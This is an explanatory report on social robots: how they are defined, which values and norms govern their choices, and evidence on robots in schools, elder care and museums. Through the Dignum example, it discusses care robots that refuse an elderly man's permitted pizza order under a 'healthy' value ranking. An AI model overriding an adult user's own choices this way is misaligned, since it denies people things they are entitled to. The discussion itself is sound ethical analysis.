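# Social robots that make ethical decisions: the values and norms they need

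## What is a social robot, and what are social values and norms?

A social robot is a machine with a physical body, designed to interact with people through social means such as speech, gaze and gesture. Researchers have built social robots since the 1990s, and some now teach children, keep older people company or guide museum visitors. A robot that interacts with people mainly by talking must decide many times a day whether to correct, remind, refuse, reassure or report someone. People use values and social norms to make these decisions, and research on the ethics of social robots is largely about how a machine might do the same.

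*Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2018) describes an elderly man, Abe, whose care robot, Robin, reminds him to take his medicine, brings it to him and picks up what he drops. Abe's son Bob is his main caregiver and is often around. If Abe asks Robin to order a pizza, which his diet plan does not allow, Robin could place the order without comment, place it and mention the diet, suggest another dish, refuse, or message Bob. None of these options is hard to program, but choosing among them is difficult because Abe is an adult who may choose his own supper, the diet is there to protect his health, and Bob would probably like to know.

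### Definitions of a social robot

An early and much-quoted definition comes from the roboticists Kerstin Dautenhahn and Aude Billard. *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2002) reports that they define social robots as embodied agents in a mixed group, a society of robots or humans. These agents recognise one another and interact socially, have histories (they interpret the world in terms of their own experience), and communicate with and learn from one another. Dautenhahn and Billard wanted it to matter which robot does what, unlike in the swarms of simple robots, modelled on ants, that engineers had built from the early 1990s. They included learning because they also wanted to study how a robot's abilities develop in the company of others, an idea that *Bringing Up Robots or the Psychology of Socially Intelligent Robots* (1999) takes from the psychologist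 Lev Vygotsky. Their definition excludes many working robots. A museum guide robot, for example, meets each visitor for a few minutes and can treat them all alike, as Fong and colleagues point out, so it doesn't need to recognise them or learn from them.

Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robotic head Kismet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a different standard. Breazeal's *Designing Sociable Robots* is about autonomous robots that interact with, communicate with and learn from people "in familiar human terms". In *Social Interactions in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Breazeal writes that people would engage such robots as creatures or partners rather than as tools. A robot that is friendly only to help people use it for some task is not sociable in this sense. Breazeal's *Toward Sociable Robots* (2003) describes how Kismet, which had no job to perform, took turns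 in conversation and regulated the exchange so that it was neither overwhelmed nor under-stimulated, with the ultimate aim of learning from people.

Breazeal did include such robots, though, in a scheme of four classes that Fong and colleagues summarise. Socially evocative robots rely on the human tendency to see a person or an animal in a thing and to care for it. Social interface robots use human-like cues to be easy to operate, but have only a shallow model of social life. Socially receptive robots are passive but can learn from people, for instance by imitation. Sociable robots seek people out to satisfy drives of their own. Fong and colleagues add three more classes: socially situated robots, which can tell people from furniture and react to them; socially embedded robots, which are also partly aware of how interaction works, including conventions such as turn-taking; and socially intelligent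 robots, which are built on deep models of human cognition.

One robot can belong to several of the seven classes, so they do not form a single scale. For their own survey, Fong and colleagues chose robots "for which social interaction plays a key role". They meant robots that show several traits from a list that includes expressing or perceiving emotion, holding a dialogue, using gaze and gesture, and maintaining a relationship. This definition includes the museum guide again, but it does not specify how large a role must be to count as key.

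In 2004, Christoph Bartneck and Jodi Forlizzi defined a social robot as an autonomous or semi-autonomous robot that interacts and communicates with people by following the behavioural norms those people expect. Of the four definitions, this one is closest to the subject of this report, and it explains why the same robot can seem sociable in one place and ill-mannered in another. But it makes good behaviour a requirement for being a social robot. Read literally, it excludes a robot tutor that keeps interrupting children, though it would be more natural to call that tutor a social robot that behaves badly. For studying such failures, it is better to define a social robot by its body and means of interaction, and to use the norms as a standard for judging it.

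Henschel, Laban and Cross (2021), in *What Makes a Robot Social*, found no universally agreed definition of a social robot in the literature, and no consensus on what makes these robots social. They report that Sarrica and colleagues looked for common ground among the definitions in articles that the *International Journal of Social Robotics* published between 2009 and 2015. Some traits recurred: a physical body, at least some autonomy, and social interaction with humans through communication, cooperation and decisions. Human onlookers then interpret the robot's behaviour as social according to current norms. This locates the norms in the observer rather than the robot, which seems the better place for them.

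People who live with robots have their own criteria. In a long-term home study that Henschel and colleagues describe, de Graaf and co-workers found that users cared most about two-way interaction, meaning the robot should respond to them socially. Users also mentioned social awareness, support and, less often, mutual respect, and they kept comparing the robot with their friends. Much of this overlaps with the scholars' definitions, but the comparison with friends does not, because the definitions deal with general social and communication capabilities and rarely address the context of the interaction.

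The disagreement causes practical problems. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) note that without a shared definition it is hard to be sure that everyone involved expects the same result. They took a humanoid robot called Pepper into two retirement villages, and chose to work with the socially evocative and social interface classes. Robots in these classes need little social cognition, so they can go into real use sooner, and van Maris and colleagues expected ethical concerns to arise for that reason.

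### Five machines as test cases

Paro is a cuddly robot in the shape of a baby harp seal, and it does not speak. It is socially evocative in Breazeal's sense, almost by design. It hardly qualifies as a social robot under Dautenhahn and Billard's definition, because it does not communicate explicitly. Bartneck and Forlizzi's definition covers it if the norms people expect it to follow can be those for a pet. Health researchers usually count it as a social robot. In a 2026 review, Kim uses "care robots" as an umbrella term for pet robots and therapeutic humanoids because they share a social interaction component. Paro is therefore a social robot, but it never has to decide what to say, and most of the ethical choices about it are made by whoever gives it to a patient.

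An avatar on a screen, by contrast, can talk but has no body, so it fails Dautenhahn and Billard's definition and lacks one of the traits that Sarrica and colleagues found to recur. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) likewise left virtual agents out of their review of the field, *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*. Yet an avatar can be just as social as a robot. *How to Express Social Presence* (2026) cites a standard definition of social presence as the degree to which someone seems a real person in mediated communication, which doesn't require a body in the room. A body expands what a robot can perceive and do. Robin can stand in Abe's bedroom, see what is on his plate and hand him the wrong pills. Communicative norms, about what to say, how and to whom, apply to the avatar almost unchanged.

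A robot vacuum cleaner has a body, works by itself and shares the home, but it was not made to interact socially, so it meets none of the four definitions. Still, its owner may talk to it. Breazeal observed that people often apply a social model to non-living things whose behaviour they cannot easily explain by the mechanism, and the philosopher Raul Hakli has built an argument on observations of this sort. According to *Carving Up Participation*, Hakli is responding to philosophers who define social interaction in terms of consciousness or intentionality and so rule robots out in advance. He argues that if people conceive of their interaction with robots as social, this is prima facie evidence that it is. This is a fair reply to those who exclude robots by definition, but it is too broad a test for which machines need conversational norms, because a vacuum cleaner has no reply to choose,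 however its owner addresses it.

It is not always clear whether a telepresence robot, roughly a video call on wheels, is a social robot. Fong and colleagues distinguish socially interactive robots from teleoperated ones, yet they also list the "robot as avatar", which represents a distant person and may have to act socially to convey that person's message. Bartneck and Forlizzi require a social robot to have at least partial autonomy. If Bob visits his father through a telepresence robot and objects to the pizza, Bob makes the remark and the robot transmits it. In many experiments, a researcher secretly controls a robot that seems to act alone, an arrangement known as the Wizard of Oz method. The person facing the robot sees a social robot, but a human makes its decisions. How social a robot looks is therefore a separate question from how much it decides for itself. Brondi (2020), in *How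 Many Facets Does a "Social Robot" Have*, found that scientific and popular definitions already differ over the degree of autonomy, and expects future controversy over autonomy and sociality.

The last of the five machines is a humanoid that speaks through a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can produce the robot's speech and plans. Earlier humanoids often disappointed people as conversation partners. Henschel and colleagues describe interviews with people who had lived or worked with Pepper for between eight months and more than three years. They had hoped for conversation but got single exchanges like those with a smart speaker. A language model can keep a conversation going, so the new humanoid easily meets the criterion of Fong and colleagues. It meets Dautenhahn and Billard's only if it remembers the people it talks to and learns from them. Whether it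 meets Bartneck and Forlizzi's depends on what it says. It has by far the widest choice of words of the five machines, and no designer has read its sentences in advance.

Whether a social robot looks human matters less than one might think. In *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, the Foundation for American Innovation warns lawmakers that the boundaries between robot forms are blurry and that rules tied to today's forms may soon be obsolete. Form also matters less to ethics, since a talking box on wheels that gives dietary advice raises most of the ethical questions that a humanoid does.

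### Values, norms, conventions, laws and roles

A value is a general standard, such as privacy, health or autonomy, by which people judge actions. The usual starting point is the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as beliefs, tied to feelings, about desirable goals. Schwartz (2022) stresses that values apply across situations, which distinguishes them from norms, and that each person ranks them. Almost any action bears on more than one value, so the trade-offs among competing values guide what people do. People are rarely aware of this, but values come to mind when an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish. Abe is therefore unlikely to think about freedom of choice when Robin turns on the television for him, but quite likely to think about it when Robin declines to order his supper.

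The theory names ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Abe's request reflects self-direction and hedonism. The diet plan reflects security and, insofar as it means following the doctor's orders, conformity. These pairs lie on opposite sides of one of the circle's two main axes, which Schwartz calls openness to change versus conservation. Schwartz holds that people everywhere experience conflict along this axis, so a better robot would not remove the conflict over the pizza.

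Abbo and colleagues doubt that a general theory covers everything at stake between people and robots. They reviewed 43 publications on robots in healthcare, education and the home and drew out values that include autonomy, connectedness, privacy, truth and welfare. A robot often supports a value in one way and undermines it in another. It can make Abe less dependent on other people but more dependent on the robot, and both effects concern autonomy. In this field, "autonomy" also has a largely unrelated meaning, a machine's capacity to operate without human control, and a very autonomous robot may leave its user with less autonomy. The researchers behind the reviewed publications all worked in North America or Western Europe, so the list reflects mainly Western concerns.

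Robin cannot work out what to say from values alone. Robin could respect Abe's freedom by staying silent, or by giving a tactful reminder and then placing the order. People in such situations often rely on something more specific, a social norm, which is a rule for a kind of situation that enough members of a community follow and expect one another to follow. Suppose, for example, that the people around Abe have a norm that a helper does not comment on what an adult chooses to eat.

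The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms as rules that people prefer to follow on condition that they have certain expectations, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Norms in the Wild*. Empirical expectations are about what people in the community actually do, such as that helpers usually keep quiet about food. Normative expectations are about what others think people ought to do, such as that others believe helpers should keep quiet. A social norm exists when people prefer to follow the rule provided that both expectations hold. If most helpers in the neighbourhood start nagging, the first expectation fails and the norm decays, even if everyone still privately finds nagging rude. If helpers merely happen to keep quiet and nobody thinks they ought to, their silence is a regularity rather than a social norm.

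Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, shows that norms depend on belief by imagining the last person left on earth. A broken chair would still exist, but the norms would be gone because nobody would be left to hold the expectations that made them up. Bicchieri also reports that people's personal convictions about what is right often fail to predict their behaviour, whereas their beliefs about what their group thinks is right predict it fairly well. It is therefore more useful for a designer to ask families what helpers usually do, and what other people would think of a helper who mentioned the diet, than to ask whether they themselves think a helper should mention it.

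The psychologist Bertram Malle, who has worked with roboticists on norms for machines, uses a simpler definition, in which a norm exists when enough people in a community follow an instruction and enough of them expect others to follow it. Bicchieri's account explains more fully why people comply, but Malle's suits robots better because both of its conditions concern the community. Robin probably does not have preferences or worry about its reputation, but it can still act as the norm requires, and the norm exists whether or not it does.

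A convention solves a coordination problem. When Abe nods, he and Robin both need the nod to mean yes, but any other sign would work if they both used it. Bicchieri argues that nobody gains by departing from such a convention, because each person's interest coincides with the community's. Social norms often require people to act in ways they otherwise wouldn't, so they need sanctions such as praise, ridicule or a cold silence. For example, a norm may discourage a daughter-in-law from saying at the table that Abe's eating will put him in hospital, even if she badly wants to.

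A legal norm is an explicit rule set by the state and backed by formal penalties. Law also applies to the pizza order. Dignum and colleagues note that Abe may choose the pizza but not its price. Rules on personal data cover whatever Robin records about Abe's eating habits.

People consider it wrong to break a moral norm, not merely odd or rude. According to Bicchieri, people follow social norms on condition that others do, while their allegiance to moral norms does not depend on others. A simple check is whether "everyone does it" would be a good excuse. It would be for someone who comments on Abe's supper in a household where everybody does so. But if Robin told Abe that the pizzeria was closed when it was open, the fact that other care robots say such things would not excuse it. Bicchieri concedes that the line between social and moral norms is debatable. Truth telling shows why, since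 the same chapter lists it among the very general norms that span all groups, though most people would also call it moral.

Norms also depend on the speaker's role. A role is a social position, such as tutor, carer or guide, that carries its own norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as rules that mark out what is appropriate, required or forbidden "for various members in different situations". A nurse who says "That isn't on your diet" is doing their job, but the same remark would be rude from someone delivering a pizza. *Expecting, Understanding, Relating, and Interacting* describes a socially intelligent robot as one that acts within the bounds of its role and of expected behaviour. Robin, however, has more than one role. As Abe's helper it should do as he asks and be discreet about it, as the keeper of his care plan it should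 speak up, and as Bob's assistant it should perhaps report. A norm conflict occurs when no available action satisfies every norm that applies.

### In what sense a robot makes an ethical decision

An ethical decision is a choice between actions in which values and norms determine which actions are acceptable. This follows Dignum and colleagues, who treat ethical decision making as a form of action selection, the process a robot's software ordinarily uses to choose among possible actions. On this account, Robin needs some way for values and norms to affect the selection, but it doesn't need a conscience or feelings about Abe.

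Many robots have no social values or norms. Dignum and colleagues note that the programmer often decides how a robot chooses between plans, either by listing them in a fixed order or by picking a criterion such as saving time or resources. This usually works well for a machine with one narrow task. But a companion robot has several unrelated tasks, and what is best for one may be bad for another, or bad in the long run.

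Their alternative is a tree that links values to norms and norms to the robot's goals, together with a ranking of the values. Robin has three values: freedom of choice, health and security. A "friendly" Robin ranks them in that order. A "healthy" Robin puts health first, then security, then freedom of choice. A "servant" Robin, meant to follow the caretaker's wishes, puts security first, then health, then freedom of choice. The ranking applies only when there is a conflict. The healthy Robin will still turn on the television when Abe asks, because doing so doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked value.

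In the pizza example, the friendly Robin orders the pizza, while the healthy and servant versions keep to the diet. Those two agree because the case depends only on whether freedom of choice ranks above or below health. They would differ over a walk on an icy morning, which might be good for Abe's health and bad for his security. The example also shows that a ranking is coarse. If health simply outranks freedom, a trivial benefit to health overrides a strong wish, and one slice on a birthday is treated the same as a pizza every night. Dignum and colleagues call their scenario extremely simplified. A ranking of values does not by itself produce the tactful compromise of ordering the pizza and mentioning the diet.

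Making decisions in this sense does not make a robot responsible for them. Dignum and colleagues write that robots "are, and will be, artefacts", and so are neither ethically nor legally responsible. The moral and legal agents are individual people or corporations, who remain liable when they give control to a machine. The robot itself can only be required to detect errors and unexpected results and to be able to call for human intervention. It then passes what they call the responsibility "token" back to the user, with enough information to show why it cannot continue alone.

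One may doubt the "will be", because it predicts something about all future machines from a claim about what kind of thing a robot is. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be a source of moral good or evil, and in that sense accountable, without being responsible for it. Both views still leave the blame with people, so the dispute matters less than it seems to. Blaming people also makes practical sense, because Robin cannot pay compensation or feel ashamed, and if the blame stopped with Robin, Abe would have nobody to complain to.

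It is harder to decide which people are responsible. Developers, manufacturers, users and policy-makers all influence a robot's decision, and Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that the chain of responsibility grows longer as more of them take part. If Bob selected the healthy setting, he should answer to his father for the refused pizza. If the manufacturer made it a default that nobody in the family knew about, the complaint should go to the manufacturer. Telling these cases apart requires a record, and Dignum and colleagues want developers to disclose who made the design choices, which groups were left out and why, and who paid for the work.

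## What do social robots do in schools, elder care and museums, and what must they decide there?

Robin is fictional, but real social robots face similar decisions in schools, elder care and museums. How much good these robots do also matters ethically, because a robot that nags or watches people is hard to justify if it doesn't help them.

### Schools

School robots mostly work as tutors or peers. A tutor explains, sets exercises and judges the answers. A peer learns alongside the child or lets the child teach it, on the theory that teaching a subject helps people learn it. In *Social robots for education*, Belpaeme, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) concluded that these robots improved both what people learned and how they felt about learning, and that they did about as well as human tutors on restricted tasks. Writing for the OECD, Belpaeme gives the robots' average learning gain as d = 0.70,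 where d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The figure for human tutoring, compared with ordinary class teaching, is 0.79, so the early robots looked nearly as effective.

In newer evidence, the effect depends on what the robot is compared with. In *Social robots* (2026), de Winter, Dodou and colleagues collected 146 studies in which a physical robot trained people in a cognitive skill. Of these, 78 had a control group, with a total of 4,819 participants. The robots had an effect of 0.75 compared with no teaching, close to Belpaeme's figure, but only 0.20 compared with a tablet, laptop or other virtual interface. The effect averaged 0.31 compared with a human teacher, but individual results ranged from clearly negative to very large.

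Much of that spread depends on whether a teacher stayed in the room. The effect was 0.88 in the 18 comparisons where the robot worked alongside a teacher, and −0.06 in the other 27, where it took the teacher's place. De Winter and colleagues conclude that schools should use robots to support teachers, not to replace them. The advice is sensible, though 0.88 probably overstates the robots' contribution, since those pupils had a robot as well as a teacher and may have gained from the extra attention. The comparison without a teacher is fairer. On the skills the researchers tested, those pupils learned about as much from a robot as from a person, which would be useful in a school that cannot find a teacher.

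However, being able to lead a drill does not mean a robot can run a class. De Winter and colleagues cite studies in which robots could not manage classroom dynamics, answer spontaneous questions or handle unexpected events. In some of the experiments they included, a hidden operator controlled the robot. *The use of social robots in classrooms*, a review of 23 field studies from 2000 to 2020, likewise found that long-term interaction with a highly autonomous robot was hard to achieve.

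The literature may also be too favourable to the robots. De Winter and colleagues had a language model score how favourably each paper described its robot, and papers reporting larger effects tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.47). This is partly expected, because people write more favourably about good results. Studies from Europe found an average effect of 0.17, and studies from elsewhere 0.53. That gap is harder to explain, and it remained after the analysis accounted for the type of control group.

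De Winter and colleagues left motivation out of their analysis, and the evidence on it is weaker. *MotiBo* (2026) compared a storytelling robot with slides and with paper. Intrinsic motivation in the robot group rose from 78 to 94 points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = .07). Behavioural engagement rose significantly with the robot, from 71 to 90, but not with the slides, where it rose from 79 to 92. The slides group still finished slightly ahead, and much of the robot group's larger gain is due to its lower starting point. The motivation that a new robot brings also typically fades quickly.

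For *Moral considerations on social robots in education*, Smakman, Vogt and Konijn held focus groups with 118 people to learn what those affected by school robots think the robots should respect. According to *Robots in education*, which summarises the wider project, participants included parents, teachers, primary school children, policymakers, government advisers and people from the robotics industry. The groups raised considerations related to 17 moral values. All of them thought social robots potentially valuable for education, and their views conflicted on only a few points. Teachers, parents and policymakers agreed especially closely. This agreement should help people who write guidelines, but it doesn't settle what a robot should say to a particular child. For example, two parents who both want a robot to be kind and honest may disagree about what it should say about a bad drawing.

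The most frequent of these decisions is how to correct pupils. Robots may help pupils partly because pupils feel less anxious with a partner that does not seem to judge them. De Winter and colleagues quote a student who felt comfortable practising English with a robot because "she is just a toy". A robot tutor that announces every error in front of the class could easily destroy this advantage. Language teachers often correct more gently by repeating the sentence correctly and carrying on. If a child says "I goed to the zoo", the robot can answer that it is nice that she went to the zoo, and ask what she saw. But the child may not notice the correction. Some researchers have instead programmed the robot to make mistakes so that errors seem normal, though this involves a little pretence.

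A robot also has to allow for the chance that it misheard. Speech recognition often fails with young children and with people who are not speaking their first language, who are among the pupils most likely to have a robot tutor. A robot therefore needs to consider more often than a teacher does whether a wrong answer was a right answer misheard, and it would do better to ask the child to repeat it than to correct something she never said. Pupils can also misunderstand the robot. In an under-resourced community school that de Winter and colleagues mention, pupils struggled with the robot's Westernised accent and relied on a human moderator to confirm what it meant.

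Correction poses a different problem for a peer robot that acts as a child's pupil. Suppose a boy teaching it fractions says that a quarter is bigger than a third because four is bigger than three. If the robot accepts this, the boy practises his mistake, but if it corrects him, it stops acting as his pupil. It can probably avoid both problems by asking him to show it with a cake, but only if its designers foresaw that a learner may need to question its teacher.

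Praise is harder to get right than correction because there is often no fact to appeal to. Suppose a girl shows the robot a poem she obviously wrote in two minutes. Children would enjoy being praised for everything at first, but they would compare what the robot told them and learn nothing from its praise. Saying nothing might discourage a beginner. Usually the robot can find something true and kind to say, such as pointing out one good line, and then suggest a change. How much to praise also depends on whether the poem is poor by the girl's own standards. A robot that meets her for twenty minutes a week mostly can't tell carelessness from a real struggle, though a teacher who has known her since September can.

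In a group, the robot must also decide who gets its time. It could give every child the same number of turns, help whoever is furthest behind, or respond to whoever asks. Several studies found that robots which adapted to each learner taught better than robots which did not. Adapting helps a child who is working alone, but in a group of five, the minutes the robot spends on one child are lost to the other four. If nobody deliberately chooses how to divide the time, the robot will favour confident children with loud voices and a standard accent, because its microphone picks up their speech most easily. The robot's presence may also change how the children treat one another. In an experiment by Chandra and colleagues, discussed by de Winter and colleagues, some children taught others. The young teachers felt more responsible for their learners' performance when a robot facilitated, although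 learning did not improve. Dividing the robot's time and managing its effect on the group are both easier when a teacher decides who needs help while the robot runs the quiz.

### Elder care

Paro, the robotic seal, has had some of the most careful testing of any social robot. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, which were randomly assigned to three groups. Residents in nine homes spent fifteen minutes alone with Paro three times a week for ten weeks. Residents in ten homes had the same sessions with a Paro that was switched off, as a plush toy, and nine homes carried on as usual. Residents with the working seal looked at it more and talked more than residents with the toy. On video, they were also less agitated than residents who had neither, but no less agitated than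 those with the toy. Ratings by the care staff showed no difference in agitation among the three groups.

Much of Paro's calming effect may therefore come from having something soft to hold. But the residents with the working seal showed more anger on video than those receiving usual care in the first and fifth weeks, though the difference was no longer significant by the tenth week.

Small trials continue to produce hopeful but unclear results. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* assigned six group homes, with 85 participants, to one or three sessions a week with Paro, a robotic seal, for a month without health professionals. Caregiver burden fell significantly with three sessions. Residents' symptoms also appeared to become less severe, but the change was not significant. Because all six homes used Paro, the trial cannot show whether the robot works better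 than a soft object such as a cushion.

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials of care robots with 2,476 patients, both older adults and children. For agitation, they could pool four trials with 484 participants, all testing Paro. Agitation was lower with Paro by an average of 0.32, on a scale similar to Cohen's d, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier analysis by Ong and colleagues, which *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* summarises, pooled 14 studies and found a statistically significant reduction of 0.38. The two estimates are similar, but Kim and Jeon used a more cautious statistical method, suited to small numbers of trials, and counted each group of residents only once per outcome. They rated none of the 34 trials as having a low risk of bias, partly because people always know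 whether they have a robot. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support the routine use of care robots.

Talking companions are mainly for older people who live alone and do not have dementia. ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, looks like a desk lamp beside a touch screen. It starts conversations, keeps track of medicines, offers to place calls and can tell a caregiver that its user feels unwell. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that public pilots of ElliQ began in New York State in 2022 and Washington State in 2024, and that Washington began to pay for it through Medicaid in 2026. Two of these researchers work for Intuition Robotics, one as its chief executive.

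The best-known claim about ElliQ is that it reduced loneliness by 95%. The claim comes from an announcement, covered by The Robot Report, in which the company and New York State's Office for the Aging described a pilot with more than 800 people. The figure could mean that loneliness fell by 95% or that 95% of users felt less lonely, and the announcement gives no comparison group. The health psychologist Elizabeth Broadbent surveyed ElliQ users, and a large majority of those who replied said it made them less lonely. She told The Robot Report that the next step would be a randomised trial.

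In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo to four weeks with the Japanese robot BOCCO emo or to a control group. Among the 68 who finished, whose average age was 82, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more with the robot than without it, on a scale from 20 to 80. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful. Participants knew which group they were in, the control group had no substitute activity, and 94% of those who finished were women. Users did not see or phone other people any more often than before.

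People in the trial spoke to BOCCO emo, but human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote most of its replies, and relatives could also send messages through it. In effect, Murayama and Takase tested a staffed messaging service delivered through a robot. They expect the result to apply to fully automatic robots too, because users of those report similar experiences. This seems optimistic, as their own participants said the human-written replies made the conversation feel authentic. In *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (2026), Murayama and Takase later reported that loneliness fell more during the trial among people who had less social contact beforehand. If that pattern holds up, companion robots are most useful to people with the least social contact.

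Meta-analyses differ on whether pet robots reduce loneliness more than talking ones. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies with 1,083 participants and found a moderate reduction in loneliness (effect size 0.59), with no significant difference between the two kinds of robot. Only eight of the studies had a control group, and there were signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Some studies tested Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which is hardly a social robot. *Digital bridges to social connection* pooled only four studies, all with an untreated comparison group, and found a large effect for robotic pets and practically none for conversational robots. With only two studies of each kind, this is at best weak evidence that a robot's conversation is not yet what makes people feel less alone.

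South Korea has gone further than most countries in putting companion robots into homes, and its government subsidises their use in elder care. One of the most widely adopted is Hyodol, a soft doll about 38 centimetres tall. Users often liken it to a friend or a grandchild, and studies have linked it to fewer depressive symptoms and better use of medicines (*Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*). It reminds people to get up, eat, exercise and take their pills (*Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*). It also asks every day about mood, pain, meals, medicine and sleep, and shares the monitoring data with guardians and local welfare centres (*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*).

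Every reminder robot must decide how hard to press, and sharing the person's answers affects that decision. A robot can mention lunch once, repeat it, give a reason, offer to ask again later or tell someone else. Many people like a simple reminder. A 72-year-old man in the Tokyo trial said it helped even though he knew his schedule. But a question about lunch puts more pressure on a person who knows that a welfare centre will see the answer. A designer who wants gentle reminders therefore has to consider both the robot's tone and who receives the data.

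It also matters whose goal the reminder serves. Berlinger and colleagues describe a sensible division in ElliQ, a robot that negotiates wellness goals with its user. If a relative suggests a goal, ElliQ asks the user and promotes it only if the user agrees. Health professionals set some of the goals, such as medicine instructions and appointment reminders, if the user has connected the robot to them. Suppose Bob wants his father, Abe, to take a walk every morning. Under these rules Abe could decline, and the robot would not bring it up at breakfast. If Abe had accepted the goal, the robot would be helping him keep his own resolution by reminding him a second time. Even then, it should probably press him less about a walk than about a meal, and most about a pill he cannot safely miss.

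Intuition Robotics' code of ethics limits how often ElliQ may approach its user each day, to avoid over-reliance. Under such a limit, the robot has to choose between reminders and everything else it might say. Inviting the user to a quiz in the morning may use up an approach that would have been better saved for a reminder to drink water in the afternoon. The limit is also hard to reconcile with the announcement from New York, which presented it as good news that some people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day. Users who start conversations themselves aren't breaking any rule, but a company that worries about over-reliance should want to know why some do it so often.

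Deciding when to report a concern about a user involves a similar judgement about thresholds. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* tested whether data from people's use of Hyodol could identify those at risk. The model caught most of them, but it also flagged many people who were not at risk. A low threshold would send health workers to people who are just having a quiet week and may lead users to hide their moods from the doll, while a high one would miss some people who need help. What the robot may share without permission is a question of confidentiality, but even with permission, somebody has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

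A 77-year-old woman in the Tokyo trial who had recently lost her husband found her daily conversations with the robot, BOCCO emo, encouraging, but human operators were answering her. An automatic robot would have to recognise that she was bereaved, remember it and change its behaviour for some time. BOCCO emo also delivered quizzes and small tasks on a fixed schedule, and a cheerful quiz on the morning after a funeral would breach a norm that almost everyone knows. The robot might also remind her of her husband's hospital appointments if they were still in the calendar. Such mistakes can happen simply because the program wasn't changed after the death, even if every message is well meant and well worded.

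The robot must then decide what to do when the person wants to talk. It could listen, ask about the husband, suggest telephoning a daughter or gently change the subject. Under ElliQ's code, the robot should strengthen human relationships and not replace them, which is a reason to suggest the call. That is good advice on most afternoons, but at three in the morning there may be nobody to call, and someone who has just begun to talk about her husband may take the suggestion to mean that the robot wants to be rid of her. A better rule might be to listen first and mention the daughter later, perhaps the next day. Whether a machine can honestly say that it is sorry is a separate question about deception.

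### Museums

Robots have guided museum visitors since the 1990s. RHINO gave tours of the Deutsches Museum in Bonn in 1997, and its successor Minerva worked at the National Museum of American History in Washington the following year. People had prepared the robots' explanations in advance, so the robots had little to decide about the exhibits. Their main social problem was getting through the crowd. Minerva had a movable face that smiled while the way was clear and frowned if visitors kept blocking its path.

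Robot guides that use language models can talk with visitors about the exhibits. Garello, Cocchella and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Gen Museum Guides*, tested a robot called Alter-Ego with 34 participants in a working museum. It answers questions and changes its route when visitors ask. Participants generally received it well, even though it sometimes misunderstood them, responded slowly or didn't respond. *NarraGuide* (2025) describes a mobile robot that let 20 people explore a geology museum remotely. Both studies were small and looked at what visitors thought, so they don't show whether people would have learned as much from a human guide or an audio guide. The evidence for museum robots is thinner than for robots in schools or elder care.

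Visitors are divided over using robots as museum guides. *Conversations with Andrea* (2025) reports what people said after meeting Andrea, a human-looking robot, in a museum. Five suggested using it as a guide or in place of a human one, while three said it would make no sense for guided tours. Some did not want it to take anyone's job. Two thought a microphone and a loudspeaker would be enough. The most common request, from eleven people, was for more languages, because visitors had to speak English with Andrea.

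A museum guide robot must decide whom to serve first. Visitors gather around it in a crowd, with children at the front and no agreed order, unlike the queue at a ticket desk. The robot could answer whoever spoke first, if it can tell who that was, or favour someone who has not yet had a turn. If it understands only English, visitors who don't speak English come last, whatever its rule about turns. Changing the route creates another conflict, because a detour to the meteorites for one visitor takes the rest of the group along. The robot can ask the others before it changes the route, as a human guide might, even if it cannot read their faces.

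A robot also needs tact to get a crowd to move. It can wait, ask people to let it through, explain why or show displeasure, as Minerva did. Waiting is polite to someone reading a label but holds up the people following the robot. A frown may work on an adult, but it can frighten a small child, and an older child may block the robot again to see the frown again. The best first step seems to be asking people to move and giving a reason, such as that the tour is going to the dinosaurs. If that fails, the robot should go round them or call a member of staff, but it must not push, because it is heavy. It would help if visitors knew what the robot was for. Five of the people who met Andrea wanted a better explanation of why it was there.

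RHINO's makers could check every sentence before the robot went into use, but a museum can't do this when its robot uses a language model, which can produce a falsehood as fluently as a fact. Visitors to *Conversations with Andrea* who knew ChatGPT raised this worry. The robot should say when it can't answer, and it needs to distinguish questions nobody can answer from those someone else can. If a child asks what colour a certain dinosaur was, the honest answer may be that nobody knows, which is interesting in itself. If she asks where the trilobites are and the robot can't answer, it should send her to the attendant, who can. How sure the robot should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong date for a fossil does little harm, but a wrong answer about which exit has a ramp could strand someone in a wheelchair.

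A museum guide's most difficult decision is how to present contested history, which starts with the choice of exhibits. For *NarraGuide*, the researchers consulted a geologist at the museum and chose 11 exhibits, partly for their connection with the area and partly for their popularity. People are unlikely to object to a choice among rocks, but in a gallery of objects that soldiers brought home from a colonial war, the choice of exhibits determines whose story visitors hear. The robot's choice of verbs does too, since "acquired" and "looted" can describe the same event.

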